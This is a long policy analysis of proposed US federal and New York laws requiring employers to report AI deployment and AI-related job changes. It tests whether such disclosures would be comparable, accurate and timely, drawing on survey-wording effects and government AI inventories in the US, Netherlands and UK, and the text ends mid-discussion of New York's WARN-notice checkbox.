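# Would mandatory corporate disclosure of AI deployment produce usable information?

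## What the proposals would require and what "usable" means

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to report specified information to a regulator, the people affected or the public. Listed companies publish audited accounts under such a duty, and US factories report the toxic chemicals they release. Lawmakers in the United States and elsewhere now want to extend this duty to AI deployment, meaning a firm's use of an AI system in its operations, whether it built or bought the system. The proposals stem mainly from concern about jobs. Officials can count layoffs, but they can't easily tell which ones happened because an employer used software to do the work instead. In July 2026, a bipartisan pair of senators was pressing for better data on AI and work, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

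Whether such reports would give anyone something to act on depends a good deal on how the duty to report is worded, and two bills have the fullest wording. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), S. 3108, on 5 November 2025. In New York, Assemblymember Harry Bronson sponsors the State Assembly's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), A.9581-B, and Senator Michelle Hinchey sponsors the identical Senate bill. They call it the AI Labor Information Act. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has also included quarterly reports on AI-related job losses in a draft of a much wider federal AI law.

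| What an employer would report | S. 3108, every quarter | A.9581-B, every year |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost | People laid off | People displaced or on reduced hours |
| Jobs gained | People hired | People hired or on longer hours |
| Posts left empty | Posts that someone held in the previous quarter and that the employer won't refill | Formerly occupied posts that the employer won't refill |
| Retraining | People the employer is retraining or helping to retrain | No item |
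| Required link to AI | "substantially due" | "due in full or in part" |
| How the employer uses AI | No item | Purposes, human oversight, frequency and length of use, handling of sensitive personal data, safeguards |

Only the New York bill would require firms to describe their AI. Under S. 3108, a listed company could run a hundred AI systems without any change in headcount and correctly report zero for all four figures. Both lists also omit changes to the tasks workers do, which experts cited by Roll Call think may be AI's biggest effect, without mass unemployment. For example, an insurance adjuster might now spend half the day checking a model's drafts, in the same job and for the same hours. New York's figures would not include that adjuster, and the federal figures would do so only if the employer considered the change retraining.

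The counts can also overlap. Suppose a company dismisses a clerk in February because software now does the clerk's work. Read literally, S. 3108 would have the company report the clerk as a layoff and also report the clerk's position, which was filled in the previous quarter, as one it won't refill, so one lost job would be counted twice. New York's bill has the same overlap, and it also combines displaced workers and workers on shorter hours in a single estimate. A firm that dismissed 100 people and a firm that cut 100 people's week by an hour would both report 100. The state's Department of Labor could fix this in the standard form that the bill orders it to design, and the federal Labor Secretary would have a general power to require further information. As drafted, though, neither bill's totals could be read as the number of jobs lost.

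### Who would have to file

S. 3108 would cover publicly traded companies and federal agencies from the start. Within 180 days of enactment, the Labor Secretary would have to issue regulations extending coverage to categories of private companies with a significant workforce, value or effect on regional or national employment. Until those regulations were issued, Cargill and Koch, two of the largest private companies in the country, would not have to report.

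The New York bill has a much wider reach. It would cover any business entity that operates in the state and either has more than fifty employees or is publicly traded. The first print in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8706B* (2026) set the threshold at one hundred employees and applied to firms "resident in" New York, which the final print changed to "doing business in". The final wording does not require the fifty employees to work in New York or limit the estimates to New York jobs, whereas the federal bill counts only people and positions in the United States. Read literally, the New York bill would require a Texas software firm with sixty staff and a few customers in Buffalo to report job changes in Austin to New York State. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, judged in *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report* that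 no other American AI workforce rule would be as broad.

The first print would have required a firm to report how many workers it had displaced, hired or put on different hours because of "increased use" of AI. Later prints also dropped the word "increased". Under the original wording, a firm would look for something that changed during the year. Under the later wording, a bank that installed a fraud-detection model ten years ago would have to consider whether the model still accounts, "in part", for a job it cut last spring.

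The New York text does not define artificial intelligence. S. 3108 uses the definition in the federal National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. New York's Department of Labor could supply a definition with its form. If it didn't, each company would decide for itself whether a spam filter or a shift-scheduling program counts as AI.

### When the data would appear, and who would see it

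Under the federal bill, employers would have 30 days after each quarter to send their figures to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the Labor Department agency that publishes the unemployment rate. By day 60, BLS would have to post a summary on its website and send it to Congress, and every second quarter it would add an analysis of the net effect on jobs. It would also have to publish the data underlying the reports, which could be the bill's most important requirement, depending on how officials read it. The bill requires procedures to protect the proprietary information of private companies but has no matching clause for listed ones, so a reader might be able to look up how many jobs a named company said it had cut because of AI. But the Secretary could instead add the questions to an existing BLS or Census Bureau survey and let firms comply by answering it. Both agencies normally promise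 survey respondents confidentiality, so the published results would be anonymous totals.

New York's timetable is slower. Firms would report by 1 March on the previous calendar year, and the department would have until 29 June, 120 days later, to send its findings to the governor and legislative leaders and post them online. The published report must contain aggregate data analysed by sector, location and business size. The bill leaves open whether a company's own filing would stay confidential.

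Because the act would take effect immediately, the first reports would be due on 1 March 2027 if it were signed in December 2026. They would cover 2026, when no firm was required to keep count.

The legislature passed A.9581-B in the first week of June 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring*, 2026), during a rush of votes at the end of the session (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). On 8 October, Governor Kathy Hochul had yet to act on more than half of the year's bills (King, *Hochul has yet to act on more than half the bills*, 2026). In November she signed another 40 and vetoed 21 (Clark, *Full list*, 2026). As of early December 2026, she does not appear to have signed or vetoed A.9581-B.

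There are only weak hints about how Hochul might decide. One of the bills she vetoed in November would have made generative AI services warn users about inaccurate answers. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) quotes her veto message, in which she objected to the bill's "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". She could make the same complaint about a single reporting duty for a sixty-person dental chain and a global bank. But she also had free-speech concerns about the warnings bill, which covered artistic work, and those apply less easily to a form that an employer files with a labor department. If she signs, the wording may still change. New York governors often sign bills in exchange for agreed changes that lawmakers pass the following year, and Clark counted at least five such deals in the November batch.

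### Deployers, developers and three audiences

Both bills would apply to deployers, the firms that use AI systems in their own operations. Separate proposals cover developers, the firms that build the systems. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes one from September 2026, under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. Deployers and developers know different things. The developer of a language model can see how much of it a hospital buys, and perhaps what kinds of requests come in. Only the hospital knows whether it uses the answers in appointment letters or in decisions about which patient to see first, and whether it hired fewer clerks as a result.

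An AI developer may also use its own models inside the company, including models it has not released, which is called internal deployment. The New York bill would cover this use, since a developer with more than fifty staff would have to describe the purposes and oversight of its own AI use like any other employer. S. 3108 would cover it only through the job counts.

What a report can do also depends on who receives it. If only a regulator sees it, firms can be fairly frank and officials can check one filing against another, but outsiders have to trust the officials to act on what they learn. A report to the affected workers can be short and specific, but it is useful only if it arrives before they lose their jobs. Layoff notices work this way, and several states have begun to include AI in them. New York has a checkbox about automation on its WARN notice, the advance warning of a mass layoff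 that larger US employers must file, and California and Connecticut have layoff-notice laws of their own. Publication lets investors, unions and journalists compare companies, but it also gives company lawyers the strongest reason to remove informative details.

The two bills would serve the first and third audiences. Firms would report to a labor department, and the public would get totals or, under the federal bill, possibly firm-level data. Neither bill would send anything to the workers whose jobs changed.

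### Four tests of usable information

For the purposes of a disclosure law, information is usable when an identified user can compare it, trust it and receive it in time to change a particular decision. A disclosure can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others.

A test of usability starts with the user and the decision, because they are the easiest parts to skip. "Policymakers" is too vague an answer unless someone names what they would decide. In October 2026, CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reported on a bill from Senator Ron Wyden that would double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. The bill responds to a feared effect of AI, but a count of AI layoffs would not change when the extra benefits begin, because they depend on the jobless rate, which BLS already publishes every month. The New York sponsors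 give a better example of a decision the data could inform. In the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), they wrote that the data would show where the state should invest in training and economic development. An official with a training budget has to choose between occupations and regions, and might choose differently if clerical jobs in Syracuse were disappearing faster than warehouse jobs in Queens.

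Comparability means that differences between two firms' reports reflect differences between the firms rather than in how they report. Accuracy means that the figure is close to the truth and that the user has some reason to believe so. Timeliness depends on the decision, since someone setting a training budget can wait a few months for evidence but a worker looking for a new job can't.

The layoff clause of S. 3108 is a good case for applying these tests, with the training official as the user. It does best on timeliness. Figures published by 30 May would cover layoffs from early January to the end of March, so the lag would be two to about five months. The figures would also be fairly comparable in form, since every employer would cover the same quarter, use the same statutory definition of AI and attach an industry code. But the clause doesn't require employers to report the occupations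 or states of the workers they lay off. The official could learn that insurers had cut 3,000 jobs because of AI without learning whether those were claims clerks or programmers, or whether any of them lived within reach of the training. The Secretary could fix this by adding two questions. Until then, the figures would mostly inform the national debate about whether AI is destroying jobs, which is useful, but less than the sponsors of such laws usually promise.

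Accuracy is harder, because it depends on how a company interprets the word "substantially". Imagine a call centre that dismisses 200 people in a year when it lost a large client, moved some work abroad and installed a chatbot that now takes a tenth of the calls. Under the federal wording, a careful manager could report no AI layoffs, since AI wasn't a substantial cause of the cuts taken together. Another could report 20, roughly the chatbot's share. In New York, where a partial cause is enough, the company should arguably report all 200. Each figure follows from the wording of a bill, but none is the number of jobs the chatbot replaced, which perhaps nobody at the company knows. Someone who understood the two standards could treat New York's total as a rough upper limit and the federal one as a more cautious estimate, but newspaper readers would probably treat both as the number of jobs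 lost to AI.

For New York, a more revealing test is one of the descriptive items, the requirement to give information on the "frequency and length of use" of AI. The drafters seem to want to measure AI integration, meaning how much a firm's work depends on AI, not just whether it uses any. That would be valuable to know, because surveys that only record whether a firm uses AI count a company with one enthusiast in marketing the same as a company that has rebuilt its claims department around a model.

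The clause's unit of measurement makes answers hard to compare. A bank's fraud detector runs continuously, forty associates at a law firm each open a chatbot for a few minutes several times a day, and a manufacturer might run one long planning job each Sunday night. All three could answer truthfully ("continuous", "daily, brief", "weekly, several hours"), but the answers could not be used to rank them by how much they depend on AI. A department that has to publish aggregate data could do little with thousands of such phrases except sort them into categories of its own. With a better unit, the answers might be fairly accurate, because business software usually keeps usage logs, and a log is better evidence than a manager's impression of why a post stayed empty.

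The information would still be late. A firm would report what it did in January 2027 in March 2028, and the public would see it by the end of that June, almost eighteen months after the fact. According to Bloomberg Law, state lawmakers who back the measure argued for it as a way to collect "real-time data". Leading AI developers release new models every few months, so an annual report would be useful for studying trends but poor for catching one as it starts. It is also unclear who would use this clause. The training official does not need it. A regulator worried about unsafe uses of AI might want it, but would first want to know what the system does and to whom, and the clause on purposes already covers some of that.

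### The case for disclosure as an argument

The argument that governments should make firms report depends on five premises, though supporters of these bills rarely set it out step by step.

1. AI deployment can be defined, well enough that firms and officials would agree on what falls under the duty.
2. Firms can find the answers, including how many job changes were due to AI.
3. Firms will give those answers fully and specifically, even where the truth is embarrassing or a vague sentence would satisfy the form.
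4. Someone will use the answers to decide something.
5. The gain is worth what the reporting costs firms and the state.

The argument needs all of the first four premises. If a firm can't tell why it left a post empty, its candour doesn't help, and a perfect figure that nobody consults changes nothing. A critic therefore has to refute only one premise, which makes the argument look weaker than it is, because none of them has to hold perfectly. Officials would compare the new data with what they have now, and where they know almost nothing, a rough number can be an improvement. But a precise-looking total built on 50,000 private guesses could also send training money to the wrong places, whereas an acknowledged gap in the data would have prompted someone to commission a proper survey.

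One argument for mandated disclosure does not depend on the fourth premise. Some defenders hold that the duty changes the firm itself, because a manager who has to write down which AI systems the company runs, and who oversees them, may find systems nobody was overseeing. If that happens often, the reports could do good even if nobody read them. This argument would support the descriptive half of the New York bill much more than the counts, and it would justify a private record, available to inspectors on request, just as much as a public filing.

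The premises also conflict with one another, so redrafting can't simply fix them one at a time. If a bill leaves AI undefined, every firm can answer using its own definition, and the totals mean little. A narrow definition makes the answers comparable but lets firms avoid reporting by staying just outside it. More questions about occupation and place would help the training official but raise costs for a company with fifty-one employees. Publishing the answers with firms' names would attract more readers but make firms more guarded. The premises therefore have to hold together for each item on the form, and within the same bill they may do so for a list of systems in use but not for a count of jobs lost.

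## What counts as AI deployment

Of the five premises, the claim that governments can define AI deployment looks the safest, because legislatures have already written definitions of AI. S. 3108 uses one from federal law, and New York's labor department could put that definition or the European Union's on its form. Either would settle whether most programs are AI. But a reporting form must also specify what firms count, because two people at the same company could agree on what AI is and still report numbers that differ by a factor of forty.

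### Two definitions and four hard cases

U.S. federal law (15 U.S.C. 9401) defines AI as a machine-based system that, given objectives set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. The system takes in information about its surroundings, turns it into a model by automated analysis, and uses the model to work out options. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that runs with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

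The clearest difference is that the EU text lists content as an output and the American text, which dates from 2020, doesn't. A model that drafts a letter to a policyholder produces content. Most lawyers would probably call it AI under American law too, because it predicts the next word, but a firm that preferred to leave its chatbots out of a disclosure could cite the American wording.

A spam filter could fall on either side of both definitions. If a company's IT staff write a list of forbidden words and the mail server deletes anything that contains them, neither law covers the filter, because the software infers nothing. If the company replaces the list with a model trained on millions of labelled emails, both laws cover it. *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), a study by the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch national audit office, draws the same line. It describes a decision tree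 that follows the rules of a benefits law as an algorithm but not AI, because people wrote the instructions and the computer didn't learn them from data. Although the line is clear enough in principle, the company's staff see only a product labelled "spam filter", and the vendor may have moved from rules to a trained model in an update.

Under S. 3108, a firm that replaced thirty clerks with a trained model would report thirty job losses, but one that replaced them with a script of fixed rules would report none. Officials planning retraining need to know about both groups, since both are out of work.

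AI features inside purchased software meet both definitions, since neither depends on who built the system, but they can be hard to notice. For example, a payroll package bought in 2019 may have gained an assistant last spring that flags odd expense claims, without the firm signing a new contract. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the Census Bureau's attempts to measure AI. The first challenge it lists is whether a business has the information it needs to answer.

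When staff use personal chatbot accounts for work, it is unclear whether the firm is using AI. The AI Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, but an employer may have no authority over a clerk's private account, or may have banned such accounts. New York's bill refers to a business's own AI use without saying whether that includes unapproved use by staff. The Dutch auditors excluded civil servants' personal use. Excluding such use can leave out a lot. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found workers using AI in 23% of American firms in the winter of 2025–26, when 18% of firms used AI in a business function, and found that workers sometimes use it where the firm hasn't adopted it.

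The last hard case is an agent that runs a whole process, such as reading an invoice, checking it against the order, querying the supplier and paying. This is AI under either law. But the agent may call several models and replace six older programs, and neither definition specifies whether a firm should report it as one system or several. Whichever number the firm reported, readers could not tell from it that a department's work now goes through the agent.

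Writing one definition of AI into law also doesn't stop people from using others. Federal agencies list their AI systems under a definition from a 2019 defence act, while S. 3108, which would require the same agencies to report on jobs, uses the 2020 definition. An agency could therefore apply one meaning of AI to its job report and another to its list of systems. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), tax officials called the definition a "moving target".

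### Four things a form could count

Once a firm knows what counts as AI, a disclosure form could ask how many AI systems it uses, meaning distinct products or models. It could ask for the number of use cases, as most government registers do, where each use case is one system applied to one purpose. It could also ask how many workers use AI, or what share of a given kind of task or decision AI carries out.

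A good measure of AI integration should change when a firm's dependence on AI changes. A count of systems mostly records purchases. A firm that replaces three narrow tools with one capable agent would report a drop from three systems to one, though its dependence may have grown. Counting use cases is somewhat better because each is tied to a purpose, but a model that drafts one memo a month counts the same as one that sets every price in a shop. Counting workers who use AI misses systems that run without a worker, and someone who uses AI to tidy up one email a week counts the same as a programmer who delegates most of their coding to it.

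The share of tasks or decisions is the only measure that rises when AI takes on more of the work and falls when it takes on less. Bonney and colleagues give some evidence that the choice of unit affects what can be learned about jobs. In their data, firms that had put AI into business functions and invested in their operations for it were more likely to see employment fall. After the researchers controlled for both factors, workers' use of AI for their own tasks was not linked to falling employment. The pattern doesn't prove that AI caused the declines, and job cuts were rare, at 2%. Still, this evidence suggests that a form counting only chatbot users would record the kind of use that is least informative about jobs.

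Counting tasks is hard because there are thousands of them. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this, using the Real-Time Population Survey, a repeated national online survey of workers. The researchers identified each worker's detailed occupation and used it to select the ten most important tasks in that job. They ran four rounds this way between August 2025 and May 2026. A labor department could use the same method, but the survey reaches only people who have tasks, so it may miss tasks that a model has taken over completely.

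### One insurer's answers

A hypothetical insurer has 2,000 employees and 1,500 chatbot licences, and 900 employees use the chatbot in a typical week. One model settles 60% of its claims, and 40 of the products it has bought contain AI.

| What the form counts | Truthful answers the insurer could give |
|---|---|
| Systems | 1, 2 or 42 |
| Use cases | 2 or 48 |
| Workers using AI | About 300, 900, 1,500 or 2,000 |
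| Tasks or decisions done by AI | 60% of claims, or 20% of claims work |

The insurer reports one system if it lists only the claims model, two if it adds the chatbot, and 42 if it also adds the purchased products. It reports two use cases if it leaves out the purchased products and counts the chatbot as one general-purpose tool. It reports 48 if it counts the claims model separately for motor, home and travel insurance, the chatbot once for each of five departments, and each of the 40 purchased products once.

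The insurer's count of workers using AI depends on how it defines use. Counting licences gives 1,500 workers, or 75% of staff, while counting weekly users gives 900, or 45%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that in November 2025 about 35% of American workers had used generative AI at work in the previous week and 12% had used it daily. At that ratio, about 300 of the insurer's 900 weekly users would be daily users. If one of the forty products is the company-wide email filter, all 2,000 employees would count as users.

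If the claims model fails and the insurer switches it off, the firm still has 41 systems and 900 weekly chatbot users, and its use-case count drops by three at most. But 60% of claims now have no one to settle them. If the chatbot fails instead, weekly users fall to zero while the insurer settles claims much as before. Likewise, if the model's share of claims had risen from 10% to 60% over the past year, then of the four measures, only the share of decisions would have changed.

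Even a measure like the share of insurance claims that AI settles needs careful wording. If a model settles 60 of every 100 claims, they are probably the easy ones. If an easy claim would take an adjuster ten minutes and a hard one an hour, the model saves 600 minutes of work and leaves 2,400 for people, so it does 20% of the work. The 60% figure might suit an insurance regulator who cares how many customers get an automated decision, while the 20% figure would suit a labor department. The definition of "settles" also matters, because an insurer could report that AI settles no claims if an adjuster glances at each of the model's decisions and clicks to approve it.

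A claims system normally records how the firm handled each claim, so the insurer could easily find the 60% figure. It would be much harder to estimate what share of 900 people's work goes through a chatbot. A sensible disclosure form might therefore cover AI's share of decisions in a few named processes, such as claims, credit, hiring and customer calls, and leave general chatbot use to surveys of workers.

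### How wording moves official figures

Changing the wording of one survey question raised the measured rate of AI use among US businesses. The Census Bureau's biweekly Business Trends and Outlook Survey draws on a sample of 1.2 million businesses. From September 2023 it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the Bureau changed this to use "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate went from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The increase came from firms reporting uses in marketing, finance and administration that the old question had left out. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the rate between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026.

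The new wording also changed how industries compared. Allen reports that the share of manufacturers reporting AI use rose by 159%, or 7.5 percentage points, and the share of professional services firms by 47%, or 10.6 points. These figures imply that manufacturers went from about 5% to 12% and professional firms from about 23% to 33%. Professional firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old question, but less than three times as likely under the new one. Anyone using the old figures to decide which industries needed help with AI would have underestimated manufacturers' use of it.

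European statisticians instead give firms a list of eight technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition, and ask whether they use any of them for any purpose. Among European firms, the share using AI for any purpose averages five times the share using it for production. The St. Louis Fed economists applied that ratio to early 2025, when the American figure was about 7%, and projected that 34% of American firms were using AI for some purpose. The reworded American question, asked months later, found only half that. The projection may be too high, since Europe's ratio need not hold in America. But the list probably explains part of the gap, because a manager who sees "speech recognition" may remember a product that "artificial intelligence" doesn't bring to mind. Two longer supplements to the Census survey, which listed more technologies or more business functions, also found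 higher rates.

The unit matters as much as the wording. Crane, Green and Soto (2025), in *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, had found rates from 5% to about 40% across surveys of firms. Allen then compared three good surveys from late 2025 and got four figures:

- 18% of firms used AI.
- 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work.
- 54% of the workforce were at firms that used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.
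- 78% of the workforce were at firms that used AI of any kind.

All four figures can be right at once. About 95% of American firms have fewer than fifty employees, and they employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms, employ 56% of workers, and are the most likely to use AI. The imaginary insurer counts the same as a bakery with two staff in a count of firms, but a thousand times as much in the survey behind the 78%, which weights firms by employment. A newspaper could call any of the four figures "the AI adoption rate", and some of the disagreement about whether AI was spreading slowly came from doing that.

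A mandatory form could improve on these surveys because officials can attach instructions and examples, and the person filling it in has time to ask colleagues. Several governments have already required their own departments to complete similar forms.

### What happened when governments had to list their AI

In December 2020, a US executive order told federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI use cases, and Congress put the duty into law two years later. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford found in *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) that roughly half or more of the agencies had filed no inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that 20 of 23 large civilian agencies had reported about 1,200 use cases, of which about 200 were in use. Only five of the 20 had given complete information for every entry. The other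 15 had gaps or errors, and two had listed things they later decided weren't AI.

GAO's 2026 audit of the IRS gives the closest look at how such a list goes wrong. The IRS reported 10 use cases in August 2022. GAO found 43 others that IRS units had started before then but that were added to the agency's internal list only in 2023 or later, so the first inventory held at most about a fifth of the projects under way. Officials blamed changing rules about what to include and the time needed to explain them to staff. By June 2025 the list had grown to 126 entries, but 62 had at least one quality problem, and more than a quarter of all entries didn't state what benefit the IRS expected. Some contractors' AI was missing altogether, including tools that criminal investigators use to gather information online, even though the IRS has a written policy that all AI belongs on the list. The insurer has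 the same problem with its forty purchased products.

GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as a single use case. The IRS had built a model to help select tax returns for research audits, and two other units then began using it to select returns for enforcement. The IRS listed all of these uses as one entry because their goals were similar. GAO wanted separate entries because the uses affected different groups of taxpayers and might carry different risks. The two agencies had the same dispute over a code translator and a chatbot for programmers, which work independently but share an inventory entry. The IRS and GAO disagreed even with guidance, so New York's employers, who have no definition, are unlikely to do better.

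The 2025 federal inventory lists 3,611 AI use cases from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or were piloting about half of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Estimates of the inventory's growth differ because they start from different 2024 totals. Government Executive reports a 105% rise from 1,757 entries, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% rise, which implies a 2024 total of over 2,100. Brookings also thinks clearer reporting guidance probably explains some of the growth. When FedScoop asked Brookings analyst Valerie Wirtschafter whether the increase came from better reporting or new uses, she answered, "It's probably both and also NASA." NASA had greatly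 expanded its own list.

Brookings also found that a change in wording affected which systems agencies flagged in the inventory. In 2024 agencies had to flag any AI that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. In 2025 they had to flag only AI that was "the principal basis" for an outcome. Among use cases that Brookings could match across the two years, 32 lost their flag, including nine Justice Department tools for law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. The insurer whose adjusters click "approve" could give the same reason. Even among the high-impact systems in use, over 85% of entries lacked some of the risk information that the rules required.

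A few agencies have only just started publishing AI inventories. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024 and released its first, with seven use cases, in March 2026. SBA's *AI inventory* (2026) also gives estimated numbers of software licences, but readers have no way to convert between use cases and licences.

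The Dutch government runs a public register of algorithms, which includes rule-based software as well as AI. For its 2024 study, the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch national audit office, asked 70 government organisations to list their AI systems, and they declared 433. Only 22 of these, or 5%, were in the register. That well-known figure overstates the failure, because 167 of the 433 systems were experiments still running and 141 had already ended. Another 120 were in use, and the organisations didn't know the status of the remaining handful. Answering a question in the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch House of Representatives, a minister pointed out that organisations don't have to register an experiment that has no effect on citizens or businesses, or a system whose effect is mainly indirect. Still, even if all 22 registered systems were in use, the register would have held fewer than one in five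 of the 120 systems in use. The auditors didn't check what the organisations declared, so the true total may be higher.

The register has since grown from 675 algorithms in January 2025 to 1,000 that September, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025). In the same letter, the responsible state secretary declined for the time being to make registration a legal duty, and asked the government's internal auditors to test whether the entries were complete and accurate. An earlier letter to the Tweede Kamer from the finance ministry describes progress within that department. The tax administration had identified 84 algorithms to consider for publication and dealt with 39, which became 35 entries after it grouped some together. Customs had published all 48 of its algorithms. The benefits agency, whose wrongful fraud accusations against parents helped prompt the register, would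 not finish until 2026, a year after the rest of the ministry.

Britain defined its list more narrowly. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard applies to tools that affect decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. The UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* lists a model that scores people's eligibility for benefits and a chatbot on a council's website as examples. If the standard applied to insurers, the claims model would need a record, but the chatbot that 900 employees use at their desks would not. Central government had to comply from 2024. By May 2025 there were 59 records, 53 of them from the previous twelve months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The total has since reached 125, according to the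 *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an account on the OECD's AI policy site, which adds that departments met a target to publish every in-scope tool they had identified as of March 2025. But the departments identified the tools themselves, so meeting the target doesn't show how many they missed. The target also excluded the public bodies attached to departments.

| Register | Early count | What the count can be set against | Latest count |
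|---|---|---|---|
| US tax service | 10 in August 2022 | 43 more projects already under way | 126 in June 2025 |
| US federal agencies | About 1,200 in fiscal 2022 | 3 of 23 agencies reported none, and 15 of the rest had gaps or errors | 3,611 for 2025 |
| Netherlands | 22 of the AI systems declared to auditors in 2024 | 433 declared, of which 120 in use | 1,000 algorithms in September 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 59 in May 2025 | Departments' own list of tools in scope | 125 in 2026 |

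Readers can't use the last column to compare how much AI the three governments use, because the American total includes planned projects, the Dutch total includes software that isn't AI, and the British total leaves out most internal tools. The lists are more useful within one country. A British benefits claimant can look up whether a department has declared a tool like the one in the guidance, and the Dutch parliament had a figure it could press ministers about. The claimant relies on individual entries and parliament relied on the gap between a register and an audit, so neither use requires an accurate total.

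### Whether a rough definition can still show a trend

Defenders of disclosure can concede nearly all of this and still reasonably argue that a measure that gets the level wrong can show the direction of change, as long as nobody changes the measure. The official unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, but economists still learn a great deal from its rises and falls. The old Census question was narrow, but the share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 6% to nearly 10% in the year to September 2025, which clearly showed that AI was spreading. The St. Louis Fed found that narrow and broad measures of AI use move together across European countries.

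The reply is strongest for a yes-or-no question that officials put to a large sample in the same words every time. It depends on a fixed definition, which New York's bill doesn't yet supply, and governments have found it hard to keep AI definitions unchanged. The Census question lasted 26 months before its wording changed. A Census economist opposed the change because it would end the Bureau's ability to track adoption from 2023 on, according to *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, a post by Ramp, a financial software company that favoured the new wording. The old question had stopped capturing most of what firms did with AI, but the new one broke the series. Federal inventories had a smaller version of the same problem, since agencies had to include every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024.

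The same words can change meaning as their readers change. Dinlersoz and colleagues point out that early voice recognition often relied on hand-written rules and wouldn't count as AI today. Allen suggests that when generative AI was new, companies worried about its security may have been reluctant to admit using it, whereas executives may now feel pressure to say their companies use it. If so, reported use would rise partly because companies had become more willing to report it.

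Measures of AI adoption agree that use is growing but differ on how fast. In the year to September 2025, the share of firms using AI grew by 68%, while in the year to November, the share of workers using generative AI on the job grew by 31%. The gap was wider in finance, at 127% for firms and about 30% for workers. A yes-or-no measure also eventually stops changing, even if firms use AI more. The insurer would have answered "yes" when its model settled a tenth of claims, and would still answer "yes" if the model settled all of them.

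Another problem with registers is that they grow as organisations find AI they already had. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that use cases at the same eleven agencies nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110. Tracking the same agencies removes the effect of newcomers, but not the effect of agencies searching harder. The IRS figures allow a rough correction. The agency's list grew twelvefold in under three years, from 10 entries to 126. But IRS units had started 84 of those 126 projects between June 2022 and June 2025, so about 42 were older, and the growth was nearer threefold, leaving aside projects the agency has since dropped. This calculation is possible only because the IRS recorded when each project began. Employers could easily report a start date for each system, but neither S. 3108 nor the New York bill would require one.

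## Whether a firm can say which job changes are due to AI

Officials would learn from a start date when the insurer switched on its claims model, but not how many people the insurer would employ if it had never bought the model. A firm needs that number for attribution, meaning a statement that AI caused a layoff, a hire or an unfilled post. S. 3108 and New York's bill are both written as if firms have the number or can work it out.

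The effect of AI on a firm's headcount is the difference between the staff it has and the staff it would have had without AI. The first figure is in the payroll records, but the firm has to estimate the second. Some firms can do this fairly well. A retailer that installs a stock-ordering model in half its shops, and waits a year before installing it in the rest, can compare staffing in the two halves. An office that buys software to do its invoice typing can make a fair guess, as long as the number of invoices hasn't changed. But most firms probably bring in AI roughly everywhere at once, in a year when sales, wages and managers change too, which makes AI's effect hard to separate out.

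The Business Council of New York State's first objection to the New York bill, in *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*, is that separating the effects of AI from those of market shifts and routine restructuring is "statistically speculative and operationally impossible". The council opposes the bill, so it is probably exaggerating somewhat. But New York already asks firms a simpler version of the question, and the answers so far are not encouraging.

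### New York's checkbox

In January 2025 New York Governor Hochul announced that employers would have to disclose in their WARN notices when mass layoffs were related to AI. According to SHRM, a human resources professional association, her plan would also have required those employers to give the affected workers access to training. That March the state's labor department added a box to its form for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks it must identify the technology.

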